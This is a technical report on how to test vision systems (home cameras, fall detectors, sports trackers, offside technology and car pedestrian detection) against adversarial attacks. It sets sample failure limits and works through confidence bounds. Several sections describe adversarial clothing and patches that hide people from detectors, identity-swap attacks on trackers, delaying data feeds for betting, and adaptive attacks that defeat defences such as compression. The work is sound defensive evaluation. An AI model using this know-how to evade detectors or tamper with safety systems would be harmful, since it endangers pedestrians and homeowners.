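Burglars can choose their outfit and route, so testers have to search for the combination that the camera misses most often. A 20% limit on the miss rate for that combination seems reasonable because few burglars are likely to prepare so carefully. If one in twenty did, the camera's overall miss rate would rise only from 5% to 5.75%, and even a prepared burglar would face at least an 80% chance of causing an alert. Someone who expects a skilled burglar, perhaps because they keep valuable jewellery at home, would need a stricter limit. The 20% limit would still rule out a camera as susceptible as YOLOv3 was to the clothing by Zhou and colleagues, which hid its wearer throughout 40% of clips.

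The requirement for falls does not include an optimised pattern, because the people with a motive to stop the alarm can unplug the camera. The limit for ordinary conditions is stricter than the one for intrusion, since a missed fall can leave someone on the floor for hours with no way to call for help. The two-minute delay gives people time to get up by themselves, which should prevent some false alarms. Even with only one false alarm per resident per month, staff in a home with 20 residents would make an unnecessary visit every day and a half.

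Most of these limits take little effort to test. At 95% confidence, testers would need 59 visits in ordinary clothes, 14 in the most effective outfit and 149 staged falls, all without a miss. The limit for real falls is looser because the evidence is much harder to collect. Showing that a detector misses at most 10% takes 46 real falls with no more than one miss. Stone and Skubic recorded about one fall per apartment a year, and at that rate the trial would need to monitor 46 homes for a year. A detector that catches 97% of falls would still fail such a trial about 40% of the time, so a manufacturer confident in its product would do better to run a larger one.

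## Sports analytics: errors, manipulation and accuracy tests

In sports tracking, detecting players is usually easier than identifying each one correctly for a whole match, because team-mates dress alike, collide and leave the frame. Identification errors rarely injure anyone, and many probably go unnoticed, since a swap between two team-mates leaves the team's totals unchanged.

### Four uses of the same data

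Clubs, broadcasters, bookmakers and referees can all use tracking data from the same match, but different errors matter to each.

| Use | Most serious error | Time to correct it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching statistics | One player's running credited to another | Hours or days | Wrong training load, or a wrong judgement of a player |
| Broadcast graphics | Wrong name on the screen | Almost none | Embarrassment |
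| Betting data | A false or late report of an event | Seconds | Money lost to someone who knew better |
| Offside decisions | A position wrong by centimetres, or the wrong moment for the pass | Seconds to a few minutes | A wrong goal, and perhaps a wrong result |

An identity swap between team-mates makes a coach's report on both players inaccurate but makes little difference to an offside decision, which depends on where the players are and which team they belong to. A 20 cm error in a player's position can reverse an offside decision but hardly changes the measured distance that player ran.

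### Stadium systems and broadcast footage

The most accurate camera systems use several fixed cameras around the stadium. Engineers measure each camera's position and direction beforehand, so software can locate a player where the lines of sight from different cameras cross. A player hidden from one camera may be visible to another. Somers, Joos and colleagues note in *SoccerNet Game State Reconstruction* that the cost of such systems restricts them to elite competitions.

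The cheaper alternative is to track players in the ordinary television picture. The camera pans and zooms, so software must first use the lines on the pitch to work out where it is pointing. The software then extends a straight line from the camera through the midpoint of the bottom edge of a player's bounding box to the ground. This assumes that the player's feet are on the grass. If the camera is 20 m high and 60 m away, and the player has jumped half a metre, the calculated position is 1.5 m too far from the camera. If the box ends at the player's waist, a metre above the ground, the error is 3.2 m. An attack that only shortens the box could therefore shift a player's calculated position by several metres.

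A television camera also shows only part of the pitch. *SoccerTrack v2* (Scott, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 54 broadcast matches in which 9 to 12 of the 22 players are visible on average, and software estimates where the others are. If a player is out of view for half a match, about 5 km of a 10 km total is an estimate. FIFA, football's world governing body, describes its separate standard for such systems in *Assessing the quality of player tracking data generated using broadcast footage*.

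### Why ordinary play is hard

At 50 frames a second, a player running at 8 m/s moves 16 cm between frames. That is much less than the width of a body, so the player's boxes in consecutive frames overlap well, and matching them is easy while the player stays in view.

Players become difficult to track when someone else hides them. Suppose a player running at 8 m/s starts braking at 5 m/s² just as an opponent blocks them from view. A tracker that assumes constant speed places them 0.6 m too far ahead after half a second and 2.5 m too far after a full second. In a crowded penalty area, another player may well be standing there. *GTATrack* (2026), which describes the winning entry in a football tracking competition, lists this irregular movement as one main cause of failure, alongside near-identical kits and players who keep leaving and re-entering the picture.

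Appearance is a weak cue for identifying a player who has been out of view for a few seconds. In *Towards long-term player tracking with graph hierarchies and domain-specific features*, Koshkina and Elder (2025) fine-tuned a network on footage of each sport and measured how often it could match a player to an image of the same player some frames later.

| Frames between the images | Football: correct matches | Ice hockey: correct matches |
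|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 79.1% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 72.2% | 26.8% |
| 300 | 62.2% | 26.6% |

In these videos, 300 frames last 12 seconds in football and 10 seconds in hockey. Hockey is harder because helmets and padding hide the faces, hair and build that distinguish footballers. Shirt numbers help when they are visible, but they are often blurred or turned away from the camera. They don't help with referees, who all wear the same uniform.

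### What a swap does to the record

Suppose a tracker swaps the identities of two team-mates for five minutes, and they cover 120 and 95 m a minute. The first player's record loses 5 × 25 = 125 m and the second player's gains it. Over 90 minutes, the first player's total falls 1.2%, from 10,800 m to 10,675 m, which is too little to look suspicious. The percentage error can be larger for rarer actions. If the first player made 3 of their 12 sprints in those five minutes and the second made none, the first player's sprint count is a quarter too low and the second player's is three too high.

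Holmberg (2026) points out in *Selective Mask Propagation for Multi-Object Tracking* that when a tracker swaps players' identities, it also credits their later passes, shots and defensive actions to the wrong players until it recovers the right identities.

HOTA, the main score in current sports benchmarks, barely falls after such a swap. It combines a detection score with an association score, and *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) notes that the published figure is an average over several limits for how well a box must fit. For each correctly placed box, the association score is the number of frames shared by the true player and the assigned identity, divided by the number that belong to either. In the example, most of the first player's boxes score 85/95, or 0.89, and those from the five-minute swap score 5/175, or 0.03. Each player's average is 0.85. If the tracker follows the other 20 players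 perfectly, the association score for the match is 0.986 and HOTA is 0.993. A tracker could therefore score 99 out of 100 even if its distance totals for two players are wrong by 125 m.

### Results on short clips

SportsMOT is a public set of 240 clips from basketball, volleyball and football broadcasts, with about 630 frames per clip. Holmberg reports the best result among the published methods he compares, in a preprint from June 2026:

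| Method | HOTA | IDF1 | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 64.1 | 71.4 | 95.9 |
| Deep-EIoU, a tracker designed for sport | 77.2 | 79.8 | 96.3 |
| NOOUGAT | 85.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| Holmberg's method | 87.2 | 93.6 | 98.1 |

ByteTrack and NOOUGAT have the same MOTA, although NOOUGAT keeps identities far better.

Holmberg's method starts with the Deep-EIoU tracker and finds frames in which the best pairing of boxes and tracks is only slightly better than the next best. In those frames, it runs a slower model that traces each player's outline, starting from an earlier frame in which no players overlap. If the outline ends up in another player's box, the method corrects the identity. A final step uses shirt number, team and appearance to join the pieces of a player's track when the player leaves the picture and returns.

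On a separate set of validation clips, the final step raised HOTA from 80.4 to 88.5, while the outlines added only 1.5 points. Players leaving the picture were the main source of identity errors. But the final step works on finished tracks, so it suits coaches' post-match analysis better than live betting.

Scores also vary widely between clips, which the average does not show. *ARC-SORT* (2026) reports scores for single validation clips ranging from 77.3 for a volleyball clip to at least 91.6 for a basketball clip.

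### Adding names and positions

SoccerNet, a research project that publishes football data and runs yearly competitions, sets a harder task called game-state reconstruction. Software receives 30 seconds of broadcast video and has to give each visible person's position on the pitch, role, team and shirt number. Somers and colleagues score it with a version of HOTA called GS-HOTA, which replaces the overlap of boxes with

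similarity = 0.05^(d²/25) × I

where d is the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions. I is 1 if the role, team and shirt number are all correct and 0 if any of them is wrong. A prediction that is 1 m off scores 0.89, one that is 3 m off scores 0.34, and at 5 m or beyond it never counts as a match. If the shirt number is wrong, even a perfect position scores zero.

In the 2025 competition, the best team scored 63.90, compared with 29.01 for the organisers' system (*SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results*, 2025). *SoccerMaster* (2025) later reported 64.1 on the public test clips. These scores suggest that combining names and positions from a single broadcast camera remains unreliable, though they can't be converted into a percentage of players correctly named.

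The 2026 competition did not include this task. A related one asked teams to find actions such as passes and tackles and credit each to the right player. *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results* (Cioppa, Giancola et al., 2026) reports a best score of 58.94 out of 100. The score penalizes both missed and false actions, and an action counts as correct only if its type, team, shirt number and time (within 12 frames) are all right. This task is closer to what a bookmaker or scout would want, but the best result is still far from error-free.

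### From thirty seconds to a whole half

Scott and colleagues filmed ten university matches with fixed cameras that covered the whole pitch, so no player left the picture. They ran a system built from published components on each full half and, separately, on its first 30 seconds. The average GS-HOTA was 31.35 for the 30-second clips and 12.25 for the full halves, and every half scored lower than its first 30 seconds.

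Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, because a longer match gives more time for an identity to go wrong. But the errors were also large in practice. In the best half of the test set, the system assigned the right team to 76% of the players it had located and the right shirt number to only 46%. It produced 345 tracks for 23 people, though most were short fragments that made little difference to the score. The more damaging error was losing an identity and then assigning it to a different player.

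The better method for assigning players to teams depended on clip length, so a company that tuned its product on short clips would have chosen the wrong one for longer footage. One method was more accurate on clips of up to two minutes, but at five minutes it was right only 52% of the time, close to chance, while the other reached 87%.

These figures come from one adapted research system tested on amateur footage, so commercial products in professional stadiums may do much better. Still, they show that a good score on 30-second clips is weak evidence of accuracy over a whole match.

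Studies of "long-term" tracking in ice hockey have so far also used clips of less than a minute. Koshkina and Elder filmed nine university games with a fixed camera that showed the whole rink, and their longest clip lasts 51 seconds. Their tracker uses shirt numbers and team colours to reconnect tracks of the same player. It reached a HOTA of 71.24 on six test clips, compared with 67.51 for ByteTrack. On football clips, it scored 90.92 with perfect boxes supplied by the researchers and 71.36 with boxes from a detector. An attack on the detector would therefore still weaken a tracker that keeps identities well.

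### Who would interfere, and how

Betting is the clearest motive for manipulating sports data, and the best-known cases involve people who enter scores by hand. In 2015 the International Tennis Federation banned Kirill Parfenov, an umpire from Kazakhstan, for life because he had contacted another official to try to manipulate the scoring of matches. The Guardian reported the following year that other umpires were suspected of delaying the entry of points by up to a minute so that gamblers could bet on points that had already finished.

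Delaying a score can be worth more to a bettor than falsifying it. Someone who bets $100 at even odds on a fair coin toss breaks even on average, but someone who already knows the result wins $100 every time. The final record is still correct, so checking it afterwards reveals nothing unless investigators compare entry times with the video. An attacker who controlled an automatic tracking feed could likewise delay it without causing any error in the model.

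Someone could profit from false tracking data if a bookmaker took bets on running distance. In the earlier example, a bet that the faster player would cover more than 10.7 km would lose because of the swap. An outsider would need access to the feed to arrange this. A bribed player could try to cause a swap on the pitch using AdvTraj, Wang and colleagues' attack that passes one person's identity to another, because its sudden stops and bursts of speed resemble normal play. However, running less would be an easier way for the player to change the statistic.

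Rival clubs have a different reason to attack, because tracking data can reveal tactics, injuries and the players a club hopes to sign. The best-documented intrusion comes from baseball. In 2016 a US court sentenced Christopher Correa, a former scouting director of the St. Louis Cardinals, to 46 months in prison for breaking into a Houston Astros database. He guessed a former colleague's new password from an old one. A perfectly robust tracker would not have prevented the break-in and would have made the stolen data more valuable.

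Adversarial patterns on kits are technically plausible. A club could hide one in its shirt design to spoil the tracking data that opponents collect from television, and it would be in view all season. But the pattern would also spoil the club's own data, and anyone could buy the shirt and study it. To disrupt a stadium tracking system, the pattern would have to work against cameras on several sides at once.

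Advertising boards are easier to change, especially digital ones, and patches in the background can mislead some trackers. But a false person detected on a board may do little harm, because software can discard anyone whose calculated position is outside the pitch. A pattern that disrupted pitch-line detection could be worse for a broadcast system, since it might shift every player's calculated position at once. This is speculation, and there seems to be no published adversarial attack on a sports tracking system in use.

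For now, attackers seem much more likely to target the people who run the feed or the passwords that protect it than to attack the detector itself.

### Testing a tracking system against a reference

FIFA certifies tracking systems by comparing them with Vicon, a motion-capture system that uses infrared cameras. According to FIFA's test manual (2025), Vicon covers an area of 40 by 30 m, and its calibration error must be below 1 mm. Players run set circuits there and play two-a-side and five-a-side games (FIFA's *New global standard for EPTS*). The area is only about 17% of a full-size pitch, and the test institute places it in the centre where possible to give each company the chance of its best result. A second, more laborious method checks tracking over the whole pitch (FIFA's *EPTS Testing Process*).

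The result is a root mean square difference. The tester squares each difference between the product and the reference, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large errors extra weight. Four errors of 10 cm and one of 100 cm average 28 cm but have a root mean square of 46 cm. Linke, Link and Lames used the same kind of measure in *Validation of electronic performance and tracking systems EPTS under field conditions* to compare video, radar and satellite tracking on 14 youth players.

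A long swap would raise this measure sharply. If the system confuses two players who are 20 m apart for 5 of 90 minutes, that alone gives each a root mean square error of 4.7 m, even though their total distance changes by only about 1%. But a short game with ten players provides little evidence of how often such swaps happen over a match with 22.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee a particular error in centimetres. FIFA (2022) rated one three-camera system, Bepro Fixed Cam, on a five-step scale from "well-above" to "well-below" industry standard. FIFA bases the scale on more than a million data points from over 30 systems and reviews it every year. A club can see how a product compares with its competitors, but the same rating may mean a different error a few years later.

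The Bepro test covered data that the company submitted within three hours after play. That delay is adequate for coaching, but betting and officiating need live data. FIFA first offered to validate live data at test events in 2021 and 2022 (*Validation of ball tracking technology and real time tracking data extends*).

The test compares only moments that the reference system captured well. If a pile-up hides the reference markers, the test may exclude the moments when trackers are most likely to fail.

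### Testing offside technology

An offside decision depends on where the attackers and defenders are when a team-mate plays the ball. In video shot at 50 frames a second, the nearest frame can be 10 milliseconds from the kick. An attacker running at 8 m/s covers 8 cm in that time, and a defender running the other way at 4 m/s adds 4 cm, so the measured gap between them can be wrong by 12 cm even if the system locates both perfectly. The semi-automated system that FIFA introduced at the 2022 World Cup reduces this error with a sensor in the ball that sends data 500 times a second (FIFA's *Semi-automated offside technology*). The gap between the same two players changes by only 2.4 cm from one sensor reading to the next.

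FIFA tests the parts of a semi-automated offside system separately. *Testing criteria for semi-automated offside technology systems* lists tests of the offside line, ball tracking, limb tracking and the automatic alert, followed by a trial of the whole system on a match, with no effect on the game. Testers check the line by comparing the system's output with surveyed points on the grass and with a marker that hangs in the air like a raised arm or foot. FIFA's *VOL testing process* requires a pass at two stadiums and says the tolerances allow for the error that always arises in locating an exact point in an image.

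An earlier edition of FIFA's *Offside Technology Test Manual* based the main test on 30 simulated offsides. If a system passed all 30, we could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of similar situations.

None of this appears to include an attacker. The detailed contents lists of the 2025 tracking manual and of the offside manual by FIFA (2026) have no headings for deliberate interference, misleading patterns or altered data.

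### What human review can catch

In the 2022 system, video officials checked the selected moment of the kick and the offside line by hand before they informed the referee. This catches obvious errors, such as a line drawn through the wrong player, but officials are much less likely to notice that a line is 10 cm out.

The safeguard has since become narrower. Refereeing World's *FIFA World Cup 2026 will be using* (2026), a blog's copy of a FIFA text, says that video officials still reviewed proposed offsides at that tournament, but that the system signalled clear ones directly to the officials on the pitch. This saves time, and clear offsides are usually safe to call. However, a large tracking error, such as mistaking a defender for an attacker, may also look like a clear offside. The assistant referee may then be the only person able to question it before play stops.

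Spectators can't use the animation shown after a decision to check it, because FIFA generates both from the same position data. If the data are wrong, the animation shows the same error and looks just as convincing. A useful check needs the original pictures, preferably from a camera that the tracking system doesn't use.

In coaching data, an analyst could look for swaps by checking only the moments when the tracker scored two pairings almost equally, since watching all 22 players for 90 minutes is impractical. Holmberg uses the same signal to decide when to run the slower model.

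### Sample requirements for coaching and officiating

As in the earlier sample requirements, the limits in this table are assumptions.

| Part | Coaching statistics | Offside decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A rival who has stolen one analyst's password | Someone who can place one design on a board beside the pitch, or an insider who can alter data on the way to the video officials |
| What the testers vary | Kits, collisions, substitutions and absences from view, over whole halves | Light, running speed, hidden limbs and the design on the board; they also delay, remove and change data |
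| Failure | More than 60 seconds of a half under another player's name, or a change to stored data without a log entry | A line more than 10 cm from the reference, or altered data that reach an official without a warning |
| Limit | 1 in 20 player-halves, and no unlogged change in 59 attempts | 1 in 100 situations, including those with the most effective design, and 1 in 100 attempts to alter data |
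| Human review | An analyst checks the moments that the tracker marks as uncertain | A video official checks every alert, including clear ones, against the original pictures |

For coaching, 59 player-halves without a failure would demonstrate the first limit at 95% confidence if they were independent. Three halves with 22 players each would supply 66, but these would not be independent, because a swap affects two players at once and everyone in a match shares the same light and kits. Ten or more matches would be much better evidence. The matches that Scott and colleagues published could serve for part of this test because they include each player's identity for whole halves, although nobody has audited those identities. They are unsuitable for testing offside technology because the recorded positions lie on a grid with steps of about a metre.

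Showing that a system meets the offside limit takes 299 situations without a failure, about ten times as many as in FIFA's earlier test. A system that uses the nearest frame from video shot at 50 frames a second cannot meet the limit, because the timing alone can cause an error of more than 10 cm. A system that detects a problem can withhold its alert with little harm, since the officials still have the assistant referee's flag and the video.

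## Designing a robustness test for a particular use

The sample requirements for cars, homes and sport all limit how often a product may fail when somebody is trying to make it fail. An ordinary accuracy test does not measure this, because the people in it behave and dress normally. Testers need a way to estimate this failure rate separately, without trying every possible attack.

### Two failure rates

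Let c be a condition, such as a front path at dusk, and let w(c) be the share of the product's use that happens in it. Let f(c, a) be the probability that the product fails in condition c under attack a. The ordinary failure rate is

R(ordinary) = Σ w(c) · f(c, no attack)

and the adversarial failure rate is

R(adversarial) = Σ w(c) · max f(c, a)

Both sums run over all conditions. The maximum covers every attack that the stated attacker can make in condition c, including doing nothing. Suppose a home camera misses visitors at these (invented) rates:

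| Condition | Share of use | No attack | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | 0.5% | 40% | 5% |
| Dusk | 20% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Night | 20% | 3% | 3% | 20% |

The ordinary failure rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1%. The adversarial rate is 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 34% for an attacker who wears pattern A by day and pattern B otherwise. An attacker with only one garment would do best with pattern A, which works 27% of the time on average. If that attacker could also choose when to come, they would come in daylight and succeed 40% of the time. The threat model has to specify which of these attackers the test represents.

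A second camera might have the same miss rates without an attack but be unaffected by either pattern. Its ordinary and adversarial failure rates would both be 1.1%, and an ordinary test could not tell it from the first camera. More ordinary footage would hardly help, because if one visitor in a million wore such a pattern and a camera missed all of them, its ordinary failure rate would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points. A high ordinary failure rate does show that the adversarial rate is at least as high, because an attacker can always do nothing.

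Random patterns are a weak test of adversarial robustness. In digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, random noise lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 92%, while their best optimised patch lowered it to 16%. Testers therefore have to search for strong attacks. Even a good search can miss stronger ones, so the true adversarial rate may be higher than the highest rate they find.

### The steps of a test

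The first step is to name the harmful event, such as a car hitting a pedestrian it should have avoided. The event determines what counts as a trial. In this example, each approach to a pedestrian is one trial, even if the camera records 100 frames of it.

Next, the testers write the threat model, which determines the attacks they may try. They then choose the conditions and estimate how common each one is. If the attacker can influence a condition, such as the time of day or the direction of approach, the testers should report the worst case for that condition separately.

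The trials can progress from cheap to expensive. Digital trials can compare thousands of patterns on recorded images, simulated trials can add movement and the rest of the product's software, and physical trials can test the few strongest attacks on the real product. A pattern that looks weak digitally may still work well in print, so a few lower-ranked patterns are worth including in the physical trials.

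At least one attack should be adaptive, meaning designed by someone who knows the product's defences. The testers also need control trials with ordinary clothing and with a random pattern, and they report what the whole product did. If a car hits the dummy in 5 of 60 runs with ordinary clothes and in 20 of 60 with the adversarial pattern, its failure rate under attack is 33%, and that rate determines whether it meets its limit. The adversarial pattern accounts for about 25 percentage points of the 33%.

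### How the measure changes the result

Under the usual attack success rate, an attack can be successful even when a box covers part of the person. Under the practical attack success rate (PASR) in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, a person is hidden only if no box overlaps them at all. PASR is also calculated per image instead of per person. An attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one person, because failing to detect one pedestrian can be enough to cause a collision.

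Of these two changes, the overlap rule lowers the result, and counting images raises it when several people are in view. If a patch has an independent 10% chance of completely hiding each of five people, it hides at least one of them in 41% of images. A crowd can also make the attack look weaker than it is, because a box around one person may touch the hidden person next to them.

The table shows results for two patches, averaged over seven detectors that the attacker had not used to make the patch. P3A is the paper's own attack and builds on T-SEA. The driving images come from seven datasets.

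| Patch | Images | Usual success rate | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, made on YOLOv2 | INRIA | 53% | 25% |
| T-SEA, made on YOLOv2 | Driving | 40% | 36% |
| P3A, made on Faster R-CNN | INRIA | 54% | 24% |
| P3A, made on Faster R-CNN | Driving | 55% | 57% |

The T-SEA patch is weaker on driving images than on INRIA by the usual measure, but stronger by PASR. On INRIA, the detector often still drew a box on part of the person with either patch, so the usual measure overstates how many people the patches hid completely.

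PASR also needs a control, such as a patch of random noise. Across the driving images and COCO photographs, random noise had a PASR of 16% to 23%, depending on the detector. A P3A patch made on YOLOv2 had a PASR of 31% on YOLOv4, compared with 18% for random noise, so optimising the patch added only 13 percentage points.

For a moving car, the longest gap in detection is more directly related to the harmful event than either rate. In the paper's slow drive-by test, the pedestrian's longest gap was between 5 and 12 frames with each of three older patches and 69 frames with the P3A patch. The paper gives only one value per patch, so it doesn't show how much these gaps vary between drives.

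### Image resolution

Attackers usually optimise patches on INRIA, where the images average about 630 by 650 pixels. The driving images average between 1,230 and 1,920 pixels wide, and pedestrians usually fill a smaller part of them. If a detector resizes every image to 640 pixels wide, a person 300 pixels tall stays the same size in a 640-pixel-wide image but shrinks to 100 pixels in a 1,920-pixel-wide one. In the wider image, a patch 60 pixels wide shrinks to 20 and loses fine detail, as it does at a distance.

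P3A addresses this by adding empty borders to about half of the training images, which enlarges them to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels without enlarging the people. Averaged over eight versions of the patch, each made on a different detector, P3A had a PASR of 55% on driving images, compared with 46% for T-SEA. Some of the improvement comes from P3A's new objective, which lowers the overlap of boxes as well as their scores. But in a separate comparison, the patch generally transferred better as the share of enlarged images increased.

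The paper's results only partly support its claim that patches made on low-resolution images perform poorly on high-resolution ones. By the usual success rate, the T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2 became weaker on driving images, but the other seven became stronger, and their average rose from 36% on INRIA to 46%. People who appear small in the image may be easier to hide with any pattern, and testing this would require a random patch on each dataset. Testing a product with images from its own camera is safer than assuming that a higher resolution protects it.

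### Testing with a screen and cardboard people

Physical trials are hard to repeat because the person never stands exactly the same way twice and the patch may move. Bagley and colleagues avoided this by mounting a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen can show different patches in exactly the same position, so any difference in the detector's scores comes from the patch.

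The tests covered distances from 2 to 9 m and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down, with a black screen and random noise as controls. The detector's scores fell with distance even without an adversarial patch, and the optimised patches generally had less effect at longer distances. Their effect also varied erratically, with large spikes at some distances, so testing at only a few widely spaced distances could give a misleading result.

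The protocol is good for comparing patches, but it does not measure how often a product would fail. Bagley and colleagues averaged the highest score from each frame. For a product with a detection threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.45 could mean that it never detects the person, if every frame scored 0.45, or that it detects the person in half of the frames, if half scored 0.9 and the rest scored zero.

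A screen also can't fully reproduce printed clothing, because it doesn't crease and it produces its own light. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from the air, notes the same problem with digital patches, which are sharper than printed ones and don't reflect the light around them. In its test, however, the printed patch was nearly as effective as the digital one, so printing doesn't always make a patch much less effective.

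Bagley and colleagues also tested their patches physically on detectors they had not used to make them, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". This matters to a tester because omitting weak results from the literature makes patches seem to transfer between detectors more reliably than they do.

### Mapping where a patch works

A single success rate depends on the mix of views in the test. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead measure a patch's operational envelope, the range of distances, angles and other viewing conditions in which it works. They photograph a real scene from many positions, and software reconstructs it in three dimensions from small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software then attaches the patch to an object in the reconstruction and renders images from new viewpoints.

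To check the method, they attached printed patches to seven objects, such as a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 300 positions on average. They compared the photographs with the reconstruction and with images from a simpler method, which distorts the flat patch to fit the view and pastes it into the image. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

| Distance | Angle from the front | Photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
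|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

The pasted patch greatly overstated the success rate for close views from the side, where the real patch almost never worked, and the reconstruction was much more accurate. Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency between the reconstruction and the photographs, but this figure compares only the overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. At 3 m or more, the reconstruction overstated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the small size of distant objects and limit their main conclusions to shorter distances.

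They then produced 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs. The attacks mostly worked best near the view the attacker had used to make the patch, and weakened as the camera moved away. Larger patches were stronger but failed at similar distances and angles to smaller ones. Simulating changes of viewpoint during the optimisation considerably widened the range of views from which the attacks worked, while penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns made little difference.

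An envelope lets testers calculate the failure rate for a particular use. If a camera sees the patch only at close range, half the time from the front and half from the side, the photographs in the table imply that the attack would succeed about 31% of the time. An attacker who can keep facing the camera would succeed 63% of the time.

This evidence comes from rigid objects, and the comparison with photographs used an image classifier rather than a person detector. The method also assumes a mostly static scene, so it would need further development and new physical checks before it could test clothing on a walking person.

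### What simulators and test beds can establish

Simulators let testers repeat a dangerous situation exactly. *CARLA GeAR* (2024), a tool that generates test images with the CARLA driving simulator, gives testers full control over photo-realistic scenarios. If the simulator also runs the product's braking software, testers can see whether a missed detection leads to a collision. A simulator cannot show how a real lens, fabric or lamp will change a pattern. Real people also move less precisely than simulated ones. The walking attack by Wang and colleagues, for example, succeeded much less often in real trials than in simulation.

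Armory is a test bed for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions. Researchers developed it in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Armory's *Scenarios* describes two tests in which a program tracks pedestrians in videos from the CARLA simulator. Each video contains a green area where software inserts the patch and adjusts it to the scene's lighting. The attacker must use the same pattern in every frame, as with a printed patch. Ordinary recordings have no green area, so Das and colleagues had to alter real videos digitally to test the same kind of attack.

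In the test with several pedestrians in Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, the stronger of two attacks reduced the tracker's HOTA from 0.55 to 0.32. Its detection score fell from 0.49 to 0.18, but its association score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. The attack therefore mostly disrupted detection and had little effect on how well the tracker kept the identities of people it still found. This would be a serious result for a car, but it is little help in estimating how often a sports system would confuse two players.

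In the test with one pedestrian, mean IoU fell from 0.55 to 0.14 (Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*). Both tests used a sample of only 20, and neither included a car that could brake or a camera that could send an alert. They can show that one tracker is more vulnerable than another in these scenes, but not how often a product would fail.

Armory also includes photographs of real places with green areas of three shapes, taken from different distances, heights and angles. The backgrounds and cameras are real, but the photographs still contain no printed patches. Another collection, APRICOT, has more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches. DARPA (2021) presents it as a way to study how well physical attacks work in the real world. But its patches are fixed, so testers can't use it to adapt an attack to a new product.

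The original Armory software is now reserved for participants in the DARPA programme, according to a copy of its notice on Ecosyste.ms. Other testers need its successor, armory-library.

### Giving the attacker knowledge of the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attack was not designed for it. Armory's baseline defence compresses each frame as a JPEG image, which removes some fine detail. The stronger attack depends on calculating how each pixel of the patch affects the result, which Armory's implementation of JPEG compression does not allow. The results for several pedestrians therefore include the defended tracker only under the weaker attack.

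A real attacker could replace the compression step with a similar function that allows the calculation, or try many patterns and keep those that survive compression. Testers should do the same before they credit a defence with any improvement. US budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* describe existing defences as brittle, partly because developers had focused on individual attack methods and partly because testing was weak.

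Adaptive attacks can also target other parts of the product. If a car requires three detections before it brakes hard, the attacker can optimise a false pedestrian to last for three frames. If a camera analyses one frame a second, an intruder can practise hiding at those moments.

### How many trials are enough

If a product fails in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

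p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a product passes 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A product that fails one time in eight could therefore pass such a test. For larger tests, the bound is about 3/n, where n is the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
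| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 20 trials raises the bound to about 22%. To show a failure rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one fails. They should decide on the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the bound unreliable.

Trials that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose 30 people each walk past a camera ten times, and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2. A common approximation divides the 300 trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. This leaves the equivalent of about 107 independent trials, which raises the bound from 1% to 2.8%. It would be better to recruit more people than to ask the same ones to walk past more often.

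The bound also covers only the attacks in the test. If testers try each of 15 garments 20 times without a failure, the bound for the most effective of the 15 is still 14%, despite the 300 trials in total. A sixteenth garment might work every time. More trials with the same garments would tighten the bound but wouldn't help testers find a more effective attack, so they should divide their budget between searching for new attacks and measuring how often the known ones work.

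### One test for each use

The table applies these steps to one harmful event in each use. The 10-second and 60-second limits come from the earlier sample requirements.

| Step | No braking | No alarm | Wrong identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | The car touches a pedestrian | The owner gets no alert within 10 seconds | A player's record contains more than 60 seconds of another player's movement in one half |
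| Attacker | A saboteur who can rent the car and give someone a garment | A burglar who owns the same camera | A bribed player who changes only how they move |
| Conditions | Speed, light, direction of crossing | Route, posture, daylight or infrared | Kits, crowding, camera position |
| Digital trials | Patterns on footage from the car's camera | Clothing on footage from the camera's usual height | Altered paths in recorded matches |
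| Simulated trials | The full driving software | Walks through a model of the garden | Full halves with simulated players |
| Physical trials | A dressed dummy on a track | An actor walking to the door | Players in a practice match |
| Adaptive attack | A pattern designed for the distances at which the car has to brake | An outfit designed for the camera's image processing and frame rate | A swap at a moment when shirt numbers are hidden |
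| Action to report | Contact and speed on impact | Whether and when the phone receives an alert | Seconds credited to the wrong player in the final record |

For the car, testers could start with the scenarios in FMVSS 127 and vary the dummy's clothing. They should also include the reflective clothing from the IIHS test. For the camera, testers can use the alarm grades to help decide how skilled the burglar should be. The camera test has to include the phone and the internet connection, because a correct detection is no use to the owner if the alert never arrives.

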